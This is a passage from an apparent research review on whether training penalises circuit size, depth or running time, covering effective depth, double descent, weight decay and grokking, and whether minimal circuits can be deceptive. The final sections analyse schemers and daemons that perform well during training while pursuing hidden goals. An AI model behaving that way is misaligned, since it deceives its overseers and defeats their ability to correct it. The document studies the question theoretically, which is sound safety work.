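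If harder tasks use more layers, then effective depth (the number of layers that contribute substantially to a task) could help to compare how much serial computation two behaviours need. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that pretrained models use more layers for harder tasks. They averaged the positions of the layers, weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens, and compared this average across levels of difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. The average didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts that had to be chained together to answer a question.

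*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reached the same conclusion for Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of its measures is the layer where the network switches from erasing parts of the running vector to strengthening them. In the 64-layer, 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, this was layer 43 on common-sense questions, 46 on grade-school maths and 43 on competition maths. Versions trained to write long chains of reasoning showed no increase in effective depth, which suggests that they gain from writing more tokens rather than from deeper passes.

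The choice of measure made more difference than the choice of task. Hu and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. They took the effective depth to be the first layer whose five most likely tokens overlapped by more than 30% with the final five. By this measure, the same model had an effective depth of 61, 60 and 60 layers on the three tasks. Another measure based on the logit lens gave a smaller model effective depths of 20, 1 and 24 layers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

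In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) suspected that averaging over many tokens had hidden real differences. They used short family stories that end in a question with a one-word answer. The stories chained two to ten relations, with 100 stories of each length. A two-relation story might say that Ann has a son Bob and Bob has a sister Cara, which makes Cara Ann's daughter. In several of the largest models tested, the logit lens began to show plausible answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference.

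Curth and colleagues then changed one relation in a story and copied the original activity back into the network at a single layer and word. If this restored the original answer, the copied activity still carried the relevant information. For longer chains, models generally began to mix information between words at earlier layers. The evidence was clearer after they retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. The answers to harder stories then appeared later in the network, and the models did worse on stories of 11 to 15 relations, perhaps because they had already used all their depth.

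The task may partly explain the small effect in pretrained models. A network can combine family relations in pairs, as it can add numbers, so ten relations need only four rounds and two relations need one. Three extra rounds would be hard to detect in a network with dozens of layers. With a chain of remembered facts, the model instead needs the first answer before it can look up the second. This may be why the models that Yao and colleagues trained to answer such questions needed layers in proportion to the number of facts. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that models they trained from scratch on maths problems used more depth for later steps. Transformers can apparently learn to use more depth on harder problems, but ordinary pretraining encourages this only weakly.

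Differences between kinds of words are larger. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens, which passes each layer's activity through a small translator to make early predictions easier to read than with the logit lens. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, a word such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so around layer 20. When Pythia recalled a fact that took three tokens to write, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

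An early correct prediction can be a default guess, though. At Pythia's first layer, over 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, and the model later changed about 80% of those predictions. "The" may reach the top early because the model predicts it almost everywhere. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by also recording when a token reached the top for the last time, which gave a similar pattern.

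*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports the effects of removing layers. The early layers matter most for retrieving information and for the probabilities a model assigns to text, while reasoning and generation also need the middle and later layers. Whether a layer seems necessary can therefore depend on the test.

### Effective depth and running time

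Some measures of effective depth compare the running vector at different layers and don't track chains of steps. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) defines a score that equals the number of layers if the vectors at different layers are unrelated, and 1 if they are all alike. Models with at least seven billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers scored between 1.15 and 2.30. These low scores don't by themselves show that the models waste nearly all their layers.

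But the running vector keeps everything that earlier layers added to it. After 32 layers of similar influence, it still shares 31 of its 32 contributions with the vector one layer before. Gahtan and colleagues prove that, even if every layer adds something entirely unrelated to the others, the score is

2L / (L + 1),

which is always below 2. For 32 layers it is 1.94. Fifteen of the 16 models they tested scored 20% to 44% below this reference value, mainly because the contributions of different layers resembled one another. The score describes how similar a network's successive states are. A low value is compatible with a long chain in which every step matters.

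Even a correct measure of the depth a behaviour uses wouldn't give the time the model takes. *Depth Exploration for LLM Decoding* (2026) notes that language models run every token through all their layers, although many tokens become predictable partway. Its method tries several stopping points in parallel and checks their predictions against the full network. This saves time because the system can act on an early prediction. For an ordinary transformer, used depth, like the edge count of an extracted circuit, gives only the running time of a machine that leaves out the unused parts.

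### The dispute over double descent

The difference between width and depth also matters to an argument about whether speed priors generalise well. As researchers make a network larger, its error on new data often falls, then rises, and then falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. The error peaks near the smallest size at which the network can fit its training data perfectly.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger treats model size as a reasonable proxy for speed, because a larger model needs more computation. A speed prior would then select the smallest model that fits the data. Error peaks at that size, so Hubinger infers that speed priors generalise badly. A commenter objected that the experiments behind this inference vary the network's width, and that networks of the same depth run at about the same speed.

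The commenter is right that researchers usually vary width in these experiments. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found double descent in ResNet-18 image classifiers of different widths, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it by widening every layer of a ResNet-18. Making each layer four times as wide multiplies the weights and the multiplications by about 16, but adds only two serial steps to each sum. Total running time therefore rises steeply while serial running time hardly changes. Hubinger's premise holds for total running time, and the commenter's holds for serial running time.

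Hubinger makes much of this reply in the post, noting that double descent doesn't seem to be evidence against a penalty on depth, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. Defending speed priors this way means giving up those based on circuit size or average running time. *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks* (2020) supports the distinction with an experiment on image classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. As the networks get deeper, their error on new data falls and then rises, with no second fall. In that setting, a mild preference for shallow networks would help.

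Double descent is also hard to apply to learned behaviours because the experiments change the size of the network, which its designers choose, while circuit counts measure the part of a network that a behaviour uses. These can move in opposite directions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reports that, past the peak, widening a network reduces its effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which changing the weights affects the fit. The larger networks generalise better, and their solutions seem simpler. Double descent is therefore evidence against choosing the smallest network that fits, but it doesn't show that behaviours with small circuits generalise badly.

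### Reading width and depth together

Width sets a maximum for depth when both are measured on the same graph, because a chain of d steps needs at least d edges. It also sets a minimum, because if an answer depends on n inputs and each gate combines two numbers, the longest chain has at least log₂ n steps. Depth can vary widely between these limits. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions in any order, but the longest chain is 10 steps if the numbers and then their sums are added in pairs, and 1,023 steps if the numbers are added one after another.

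A behaviour with low width, meaning few edges, has a short description given the rest of the network and takes little total time to run on its own, whatever its depth. If its depth is also low, as it must be for the nine-edge circuit that closes a quotation mark, the behaviour is low on every measure. If its edges instead form a long chain, as in DeepSeek's repeated normalisations, its serial running time is high relative to the work it does, and extra processors can't shorten it. Such a behaviour would incur a heavy penalty for serial time but almost none for its number of parts.

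High width with low depth suggests a lot of stored information or a lot of parallel work. The random look-up table in the earlier example has a depth of only about 40 but is wide because its contents are long. Hubinger's collision model would also be wide and shallow if it applied the same rule to 300 pairs of spheres at once, but its description could be short, since the copies are identical. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to check whether the parts resemble one another. The researcher still has to check this when width and depth are combined into one number, as in Jacot's size measure, which gives more weight to gates spread over many layers.

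When a circuit's edge or feature count and its depth are both high, the behaviour takes many steps that have to happen in order, provided that the circuit has no shallower equivalent. The total and serial running times are then long, but the description can still be short if the steps repeat one procedure. In an ordinary transformer, finding out whether the steps repeat requires comparing the weights at different layers.

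## Whether training penalises the number of parts a behaviour uses

The number of edges, features or serial steps behind a behaviour affects what a network learns only if training penalises larger numbers. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, doesn't penalise them directly, because it depends only on the network's outputs. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on every training input have the same loss, however many weights each relies on. Adding a penalty for running time wouldn't help in a dense network, because its running time is the same for every setting of the weights, so the penalty's gradient would be zero.

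A penalty on parts or steps therefore has to come from somewhere else. These are the main candidates:

| Training pressure | What raises the penalty | Cost it falls on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on a dense pass | Worse predictions | None |
| Weight decay | Larger stored weights | Description length, roughly |
| Limited parameters | Weights that other behaviours could have used | Description length |
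| Interference between features | More features active on the same input | Parts used per input, but no actual time |
| Limited layers | Longer chains, if later steps need the result | Serial time |
| Sparsity penalty on weights | More non-zero weights | Description length |
| Sparsity penalty on activations | More active features per input | Total time, if the hardware skips inactive parts |
| Length penalty on written reasoning | More tokens | Total and serial time |

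### Whether priors apply to a network of fixed size

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticised the argument that training will probably produce schemers because so many goals could motivate scheming. In the comments, Hubinger defended this style of reasoning if it rests on a consistent formalism. Belrose replied that deep learning searches over the parameters of one arithmetic circuit, whose structure, size and running time never change, and not over programs or circuits of different lengths. Belrose concluded that simplicity, speed and circuit priors are all irrelevant. Hubinger answered that it is trivially easy to restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size. Belrose didn't see how and asked for an example.

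A random choice among strings of equal length still favours programs with a short description length. Suppose a machine runs every 1,000-bit string, reading each one until the program ends and ignoring the rest. A 100-bit program can have any of 2^900 endings, so it accounts for a share of 2^(−100) of the strings, which is its weight under the simplicity prior. Similarly, a behaviour that needs specific values for only a few of a network's weights, and works whatever the others are, occupies more of the space of possible weights than a behaviour that needs specific values for many.

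The same trick doesn't produce a penalty on running time. If the machine stops every program after a million steps, programs that need longer drop out, but a program that takes 900,000 steps keeps as much weight as a program of the same length that takes ten. Elsewhere in the comments, Hubinger made the related suggestion that larger networks favour simplicity more strongly because their search includes algorithms that take more computation. Belrose's objection therefore succeeds against a penalty on running time itself, but not against one on description length. Circuit-size priors are justified only to the extent that a circuit's size determines how many weights have to take particular values.

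Experiments are needed to tell whether real networks behave like the 1,000-bit strings. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied small image classifiers in which every weight is 1 or −1. The basic model has 75,958 weights and so 2^75,958 possible settings. Among the settings that classified every training image correctly, they estimated how many gave each level of accuracy on new images. They compared the most common level with the accuracy gradient descent achieved. Gradient descent was more accurate, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600. The architecture alone therefore seems to favour functions that generalise, at least once there is enough data, even though every setting has the same size and running time.

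Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested more directly whether trained networks behave as if description length were costly. Their theory assumes that a learner chooses the model p that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the model's description length, N is the number of training examples and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example that the model's imperfect predictions cost. The team trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. The colour of the digit was a simple but unreliable clue, its shape was a more complex and reliable one, and small watermarks gave accurate clues that took a lot of memorising. As the amount of data grew, the networks changed which clue they used in the order that the theory predicted.

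Suppose using the shape takes 2,000 more bits to describe than using the colour but saves 0.1 bits per image. Using the shape then gives a shorter total description once there are more than 20,000 images. Language models are trained on such large datasets that a description-length penalty of this kind would rarely outweigh even a tiny gain in accuracy. But if two behaviours fit the training data equally well, as those of an honest model and a successful schemer might, the data term is the same for both, and the penalty favours the one with the shorter description however large the dataset is.

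*Deep learning as program synthesis* goes further than either experiment and proposes that deep learning works because it searches for simple, compositional programs. Belrose and Hubinger's dispute doesn't depend on this being true. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* describes training as tuning a fixed amount of computation, such as 50 serial steps with 100 million multiplications and additions each. Behaviours can still compete for shares of this fixed total, because a network that uses part of it to compare many possible plans has less left for everything else. In a comment, the post's author adds that gradient descent holds time and memory fixed while selecting for a small parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

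### Weight decay and circuit efficiency

Weight decay is the usual source of pressure toward a small norm. The best evidence about its effects comes from *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, switches to a solution that also works on new ones. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the switch to competition between two circuits. It defines a circuit's efficiency by how large a logit the circuit produces for a given parameter norm. A logit is the score a network gives an answer before converting scores to probabilities.

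The training objective in their account is

error + α · ½ · (parameter norm)²,

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still reduce its error by raising the logits of the right answers, which makes it more confident. Larger weights raise the logits, but weight decay makes larger weights costly. If the generalising circuit produces the same logits with less norm, training can lower the objective by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one. The switch comes late because the network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

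Varma and colleagues first tried this in a simulation with two hard-coded look-up tables of adjustable strength. When the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation showed grokking. When they made it less efficient, performance on new examples never improved. When both tables were equally quick to learn, performance improved without a delay.

They then trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 113² = 12,769 possible questions. To isolate memorisation, they gave the training questions random answers, so there was no rule to learn. To produce a given logit, these networks needed a larger norm as the number of examples grew, while networks that had learned the rule needed the same norm regardless. Efficiency varied a lot between networks, and some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising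 ones.

This pattern suggests a critical dataset size, below which memorising is the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had learned the rule from all the questions and continuing to train them on a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other questions collapsed to near zero, which they call "ungrokking". As they had predicted, the size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. They also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 questions, slightly above the estimated critical size. At least six ended with intermediate accuracy, in one case 83%, as if the two circuits were about equally strong.

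The penalty in these experiments behaves much more like a penalty on description length than one on running time. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so memorising it takes about 6.8 bits. A table of 2,000 random answers takes about 13,600 bits and a table of 10,000 takes about 68,000, whereas the rule for addition is equally short in both cases. The network's running time is also the same in both cases, whichever solution it uses. A larger table would probably need more edges too, so an edge count would rise with the norm, but the penalty differs between the two solutions because the table has to store the answers.

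### Later work on grokking

In more recent studies, weight decay also had a strong effect, but only within a limited range. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) trained ten networks at each of eight weight decay strengths. None grokked at 0.001 or 0.01, all did from 0.1 to 1, three did at 2 and none did at 5. As the strength rose from 0.1 to 1, the average time to grok fell from 12,700 steps to 2,100. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), networks of about 12,000 parameters grokked a small addition task in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% at a strength of 0.1 and none at 1. Too much weight decay apparently prevents a network from learning any solution.

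It is less clear that a smaller norm causes the switch. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of equal width generalised at similar norms, although some took much longer to do so. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that causation could run the other way, because finding a general rule may let a network shrink its weights without losing accuracy. The paper attributes grokking to the size of each update relative to the weights. When the experimenters kept the norm fixed by repeatedly rescaling the weights, networks could still generalise quickly and consistently.

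Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested causation by holding the norm at a chosen level throughout training. They first recorded the norm at which freely trained networks grokked, and then held new networks at a multiple ρ of it. The networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at, but the time they took grew roughly as

e^(7.5ρ).

Holding the norm 10% higher therefore about doubled the time to generalise. Varying the norm across the tested range changed the time about 19-fold, while varying the learning rate changed it about twofold. Rescaling the weights once before continuing training had little effect. So the norm controlled when these networks generalised, but not whether they did.

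The efficiency account could still explain this result, even though weight decay can't reduce a norm that researchers hold constant. A constant norm is another fixed total that the circuits share, so moving some of it from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one would still raise the logits and reduce the error. Truong and colleagues didn't intervene on the circuits themselves, so this explanation remains untested.

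*When Data Falls Short* (2025) argues more directly against the efficiency account, because its networks grokked without weight decay while their norms rose. Grokking therefore requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm. This doesn't show that the memorising circuit was more efficient, since that would require comparing the norms the two circuits need to produce the same logits. Varma and colleagues already knew that networks can grok without weight decay, and suggested that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. They accept that their explanation is incomplete, and the newer results support this.

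Results from networks without normalisation may be a poor guide to how strongly weight decay affects large language models, most of which use normalisation of some kind. Truong and colleagues found that layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal vectors, changes the relationship between norm and timing. If a normalisation step follows a group of weights, doubling those weights can leave the output unchanged, so their size is weak evidence of which algorithm the network runs.

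### Why weight decay doesn't count edges

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, not the number of edges, even where it favours short descriptions. Many small weights can therefore have a smaller penalty than one large weight. Suppose 100 neurons already carry the same signal. A later neuron can receive it through one edge of weight 1, with a penalty of 1² = 1, or through 100 edges of weight 0.01, with a total penalty of 100 × 0.01² = 0.01.

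The advantage disappears if the network has to make the copies itself. One neuron with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1 has a weight-decay penalty of 2. A hundred neurons with incoming and outgoing weights of 0.1 pass on the same total signal and have the same penalty, 100 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 2, even though they use 200 edges instead of 2. Musat's theorem avoids this difficulty by not allowing non-zero weights below a certain size.

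Weight decay doesn't consistently penalise serial steps either. Suppose a chain of steps has to multiply a signal by 100. The penalty, taken as the sum of squared weights, is 10,000 for one step with a weight of 100, 200 for two steps with weights of 10, and about 25 for ten steps with weights of about 1.58. If the chain only has to pass the signal on unchanged, each step adds 1 to the penalty, so shorter chains are penalised less. In a looped network, each stored weight is penalised once, whether the loop runs once or 100 times.

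Musat notes that modern training usually shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding their squares to the loss. This breaks the classical interpretation of weight decay as a prior over the weights. Treating weight decay as a rough penalty on stored information is therefore safer than treating it as a prior with a known formula.

### Competition for parameters and activations

Training can favour using fewer parts even without weight decay, because parts a network uses for one behaviour may be unavailable for another. The looped models described earlier store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a behaviour that needs 1,000 weights to itself takes up room for about 2,000 bits of facts. The penalty is the increase in loss from leaving out the least useful 2,000 bits. It is close to zero if the network has plenty of spare parameters, and probably higher in a language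 model trained on far more text than it can memorise.

This penalty is on description length, since a parameter takes up the same space however often the network uses it. It applies only to weights that the behaviour adds. If a circuit has 2,300 edges but other behaviours need 2,000 of them, removing the behaviour frees only 300. Counting the whole circuit could therefore greatly overstate how much training would save by removing the behaviour.

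Varma and colleagues mention interference between circuits and limited room in a network's activations as further constraints. Interference is the closest thing in ordinary training to a penalty on active features. A network represents more features than its internal vectors have entries, so the features can't all point in perpendicular directions, and each active one adds some noise to the others. If the directions are random, the vectors have d entries and k other features are active at strength 1, the typical size of the noise is

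√(k / d).

In a vector with 4,096 entries, the noise in reading a feature is 0.125 when 64 features are active and 0.25 when 256 are. A behaviour that activates many features therefore makes other features harder to read on the same input, which could increase the loss, although the network takes the same time to run. Training may also reduce the noise by giving features that often occur together nearly perpendicular directions. A mechanism that runs on one input in a million causes interference only on that input, so this penalty would barely affect it.

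### Competition for layers

The number of layers limits serial steps in a similar way. Suppose a network has 30 layers, and one behaviour takes 12 steps to produce a result that another behaviour uses in a further 20 steps. Together they need 32 steps, so the network can't run them in sequence unless training finds a shorter method for one of them. If neither behaviour needs the other's result, both can run in the same layers, and saving a step in one doesn't help the other. Limited depth therefore penalises serial time only for behaviours in a chain whose length is close to the limit.

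Some researchers think that training has a more general bias toward shallow computation. Belrose and Pope argue that deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, which would make the chains of reasoning behind scheming hard to implement. Their argument relies on one behaviour needing more serial steps than another inside the same network, so it is in tension with the claim that nothing like a speed prior applies to a fixed architecture. A commenter on *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* also pointed to research suggesting that gradient descent already favours minimal depth, and proposed adjusting that bias to control how strongly training favours speed.

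One possible reason is that long chains are slow to learn. In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, a circuit's strength is the product of two numbers, so the gradient on each is proportional to the other. If a chain has five factors that all start at 0.1, the gradient on each is proportional to 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. With two factors, it is proportional to 0.1, which is 1,000 times larger. This delays learning but does not penalise long chains permanently. In grokking, the circuit that the network learns more slowly can still replace the faster one.

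### Direct penalties on parts and tokens

Researchers can also penalise parts directly. Unlike weight decay, a penalty on the number of non-zero weights is 100 times as large for 100 small edges as for one large edge. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute sizes would be the same for both in the earlier example, where 100 edges of 0.01 replace one edge of 1. Truong and colleagues cite experiments by Notsawo and colleagues in which penalties that favour sparse or low-rank solutions also produced grokking, often while the ordinary norm grew. So a penalty on parts can also favour general rules, and the norm may not reflect its effect.

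Gao and colleagues imposed such a limit by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. Because the total number of non-zero weights was fixed and small, the more of them one behaviour used, the fewer were left for others. This strongly favours short descriptions, but language models aren't normally trained this way. A limit on active features doesn't shorten the description, and it saves time only on hardware that skips inactive parts.

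A penalty on the length of written reasoning is the clearest case of training that favours speed. The model generates tokens one at a time, so the penalty applies to both total and serial time. If each token reduces the reward by 0.001, 50 extra tokens reduce it by 0.05, whether the model uses a hundred edges per token or a million. Reasoning that fits inside a forward pass the model would have run anyway isn't penalised, so training could reduce the penalty by shortening the written reasoning or by moving some of it into those passes.

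## Whether the smallest circuit for a task can contain a deceptive goal

Suppose a training process could return the smallest circuit that does a task, instead of whichever network gradient descent reaches. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether that circuit could be a "daemon", meaning a system that pursues its own goal and does the task well only while doing so serves that goal. A schemer is one kind of daemon.

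Christiano was fairly sure that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff's simplicity prior, which puts no limit on computation, but he suspected that selecting purely for computational efficiency would avoid them. He didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, for instance by reusing weights. He hoped that answering it would produce concepts that help with more important problems.

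### Cutting out the reasoning

Christiano's intuition is that a daemon does computation the task doesn't need. If part of the circuit reasons about whether to predict well, and always concludes that it should, then a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict well. Without that reasoning, the smaller circuit also couldn't decide to stop predicting well.

In the simplest case, this intuition can be proved. Suppose a circuit has a million gates, 2,000 of which only compute whether to cooperate and output the result on one wire. If that wire carries a 1 on every scored input, replacing it with a constant 1 leaves the score unchanged and makes the 2,000 gates unnecessary, so the original circuit was not the smallest. By the same argument, a smallest circuit can't contain any gate that gives the same output on every scored input. This rules out a separate check for whether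 training has ended, if the check always outputs "no" during training.

However, the decision might not be carried by any single wire. Christiano worried that a daemon could be cryptographically obfuscated, with its parts so tangled that no efficient procedure could turn the circuit into a smaller one that still does the task. A commenter replied that the smaller circuit only has to exist, not be efficient to find. That is correct, but the obvious way to prove that it exists is to give a procedure for building it, and obfuscation rules out the efficient procedures.

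The intuition treats the gate count more as a running time than as a description length. Suppose the reasoning produces a 500-bit statement of what training rewards, and this statement is the same for every input. A circuit can replace the reasoning with 500 constants, which add no gates. But if a 300-bit routine could derive the statement, a program that stored it instead would be 200 bits longer. A penalty on circuit size would therefore remove the reasoning, while a simplicity prior would keep it, however long the routine runs.

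The intuition is weaker for depth. If the reasoning takes 200 levels of gates and runs alongside 1,000 levels of work on the task, removing it saves only the level or two that combine the results. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* states the conjecture that minimal programs are not deceptive for four measures: circuit size, circuit depth, and the average and maximum number of steps a Turing machine takes. The intuition is also weaker for the maximum number of steps, because a program could skip the reasoning on its slowest input and do it on all the others.

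### Goals that need no extra reasoning

Some daemons do no unnecessary reasoning. One commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of human evolution, which produced people who want food and friends rather than people who calculate how to leave the most descendants. A small circuit might likewise pursue useful subgoals directly, because deriving them from the real objective would take more gates. It would then keep pursuing those subgoals in environments where they no longer serve the objective.

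Christiano accepted the point, and participants in the discussion began to distinguish "upstream" from "downstream" daemons. An upstream daemon wants something that tends to produce good performance, as wanting food tends to produce descendants. A downstream daemon performs well because good performance gets it something else. Christiano thought the intuition about minimal circuits could apply only to downstream daemons, which include schemers.

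In other examples from the comments, the task itself requires an agent. The smallest circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a game may have to contain a model of the opponent, and an opponent who knows this could play one way during training and another way later. The conjecture in the 2022 review therefore covers only tasks that don't require deception.

### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive even when the task doesn't call for deception. Hubinger calls a model's behaviour deceptive when the model generalises in a way that produces a malign failure. The argument has two assumptions and a short proof.

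A task T consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for choosing the first state, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each action. A policy π chooses the actions, and V_T(π) is the total reward it can expect. Take a family of N tasks and a required score B, and let π_learn be the smallest circuit for which

(1/N) × Σ V_T(π_learn) ≥ B, summed over all tasks T in the family.

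Hubinger first assumes that the tasks are varied enough for π_learn to work by learning. A typical task might be "classify this image according to this training data", and the smallest circuit that handles all such tasks would search for a policy that fits the data and then run it. Hubinger also assumes that on at least one task, T_bad, the policy that π_learn finds and runs is deceptive.

The proof merges the family into a single task, T*. The states of T* are the states of all the original tasks, kept separate. T* begins by picking one of the tasks at random, with equal probability, and then follows that task's rules and rewards to the end. No action leads from one task to another. The expected reward is therefore

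V_T*(π) = (1/N) × Σ V_T(π),

which is the same average as before. If there are 1,000 tasks and a circuit averages 0.9 across them, it scores 0.9 on T*. Exactly the same circuits reach the required score, so the smallest one is again π_learn. Since T* includes every state of T_bad, π_learn behaves deceptively somewhere in T*.

Hubinger proved that if the smallest circuit for a family of tasks is deceptive on one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. A commenter on the post pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception, so every line would still hold if "is deceptive in some state" were replaced by "outputs a 7 in some state". The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches for a policy. The converse is trivial because a single task is a family of one, so the proof shows only that two open questions are equivalent.

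Hubinger agreed that the result is more general and replied that the details about search are there to make the assumptions plausible. The case for deceptive minimal circuits therefore depends entirely on those assumptions. The proof doesn't depend on how much each gate adds to a circuit's size, so it would also work for the shallowest circuit, the shortest program or the network with the smallest parameter norm.

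The required score is also an average, so the second assumption is easier to satisfy than it looks. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, failing completely on one task in 1,000 lowers the average by at most 0.001. The smallest circuit might misbehave on T_bad because handling it properly would take more gates than the circuit needs to reach the required score. Requiring a good score on every task would rule this out. The policy would then have to perform well in the states that affect its score and misbehave only in other states, which is closer to what people fear from a schemer.

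### Whether the smallest circuit would learn

Another commenter doubted the first assumption. People use machine learning because they can't write a direct solution to a problem like image recognition, but such a solution would be faster. The pressure that removes deceptive reasoning should remove the search too, leaving only its result. A circuit that handles several tasks could identify the current task and then run a stored policy for it.

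Hubinger answers that the smallest circuit for a small family of tasks probably would look like a look-up table, but that the table grows with every added task while a learning algorithm doesn't. Suppose a look-up table needs 500 gates to store the policy for each task, and a general learner needs 10 million gates in total. The learner is then the smaller circuit for any family of more than 20,000 tasks.

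Here the gate count works as a measure of description length. The table takes more gates than the learner because the circuit has to contain all 20,000 policies, although it uses only one on any input. As with the random table earlier, a machine that can go straight to one entry needs only about 15 steps to find it, whereas the learner has to repeat its training on every input. A penalty on running time alone would therefore favour the table.

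Minimizing depth also favours the table. Finding an entry takes about two levels per bit of the task's index, so 20,000 tasks need about 30 levels, and each doubling of the number of tasks adds two more. If the learner is 5,000 levels deep, the table is shallower until there are about 2^2,500 tasks. Only a limit on the circuit's size would rule out the table before then, so Hubinger's first assumption is much less plausible for depth than for size.

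In Christiano's example, the answer to "should I predict well?" is the same on every input, so a circuit could drop the deceptive reasoning and use a constant instead. Where the learner does win, the circuit cannot drop the search in this way, because the policy it finds depends on the training data it receives as input. The wires that carry the policy have different values for different tasks, so no constant can replace them. This also means that the deceptive reasoning has no gates of its own to remove. It is part of a policy that the circuit writes and runs on T_bad, using the same gates that write and run harmless policies on other tasks.

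The commenter still expected the best solution to combine very good heuristics rather than run a general search. Neither side can currently prove its case, because it is hard to show that a task needs a large circuit. Hubinger's example of finding the lowest point of any convex (bowl-shaped) function is persuasive for that kind of problem, since a method such as gradient descent works for all such functions and a list of answers would be enormous. But such a method falls far short of a learner that could produce a schemer.

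### Why a fast search finds simple algorithms

The second assumption needs a reason to think that the policy a small circuit finds might be deceptive. Hubinger argues that the fastest way to search for an algorithm doesn't find the fastest algorithm, so even the smallest possible circuit need not contain an equally efficient policy. *Musings on the Speed Prior* adds that a fast search will favour the algorithms that are easiest to reach, which are likely to be simple ones.

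A search's running time shows why. James Lucassen, who worked on the problem under Hubinger's mentorship, splits it into parts:

r = n(m + f + l) + f*,

where n is the number of candidates the search tries, m is the time to generate one, f the time to run it, l the time to evaluate the result, and f* the time to run the chosen algorithm at the end. If a search tries a million candidates and each takes about as long to run as the winner, f* is less than a millionth of the total. A penalty on r therefore puts strong pressure on the length of the search and almost none on the speed of the algorithm it returns.

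Lucassen studied a simple search called dovetailing, which the 2022 review also describes. Like Schmidhuber's FAST, it runs programs side by side, but it takes them from a list ordered by length. In each round, it starts the next program on the list and runs every program started so far, including the new one, for one step. A program at position p that takes t steps finishes in round p + t − 1. Since the number of programs doubles with each extra bit, a program of ℓ bits is at roughly position 2^ℓ.

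Suppose two programs solve the task. The simple one is 20 bits long and takes 10,000 steps, and the fast one is 30 bits long and takes 100 steps. The simple program finishes in round 1,058,575 and the fast one in round 1,073,741,923, so the search returns the simple program. By then the search has run about 560 billion steps. Continuing until it found the fast program would take about a million times as many steps, to find a program that takes 9,900 fewer steps.

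The search takes some account of speed, because it would return the fast program if the simple one needed more than about a billion steps. But its trade-off is very different from the outer penalty's. According to Hubinger, a simplicity-biased search like this one is likely to return a deceptive model, for the same reason that a simplicity prior is thought to favour schemers.

In this step, unlike the previous one, the gate count measures running time. A dovetailing search is a very short program, so a simplicity prior would barely penalise continuing it to a billion rounds. A circuit needs new gates for every step, so the smallest circuit stops the search early. Hubinger's argument therefore relies on circuit size reflecting both description length and running time. Learning is worthwhile because encoding a large table takes many gates, but a long search also takes many gates, so the learner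 settles for a simple policy.

The conclusion about fast search can reverse when circuits are measured by depth. A circuit with enough gates could test all programs of up to 30 bits at once. Simulating t steps takes about 2t levels, and picking a winner from around two billion candidates takes perhaps another hundred. The circuit could find the fast program in about 300 levels, while testing the simple program alone would take 20,000. The shallowest search would therefore return the program that finishes soonest, but it would need about two billion copies of the testing circuit. A limit on total size would restrict how many programs the circuit could test, which would restore some of the preference for simple ones.

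### Whether the search for small circuits is at fault

A later commenter on Christiano's post called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing answer to the original question, because a minimal circuit may do learning internally and so produce deceptive models. The commenter then asked whether the search for small circuits itself causes the problem, or whether the cause is always something else. In Hubinger's construction, the outer search picks a circuit that Hubinger describes as "sort of trying to do the right thing". The deceptive policy comes from a second search, which runs inside the circuit and follows a different rule.

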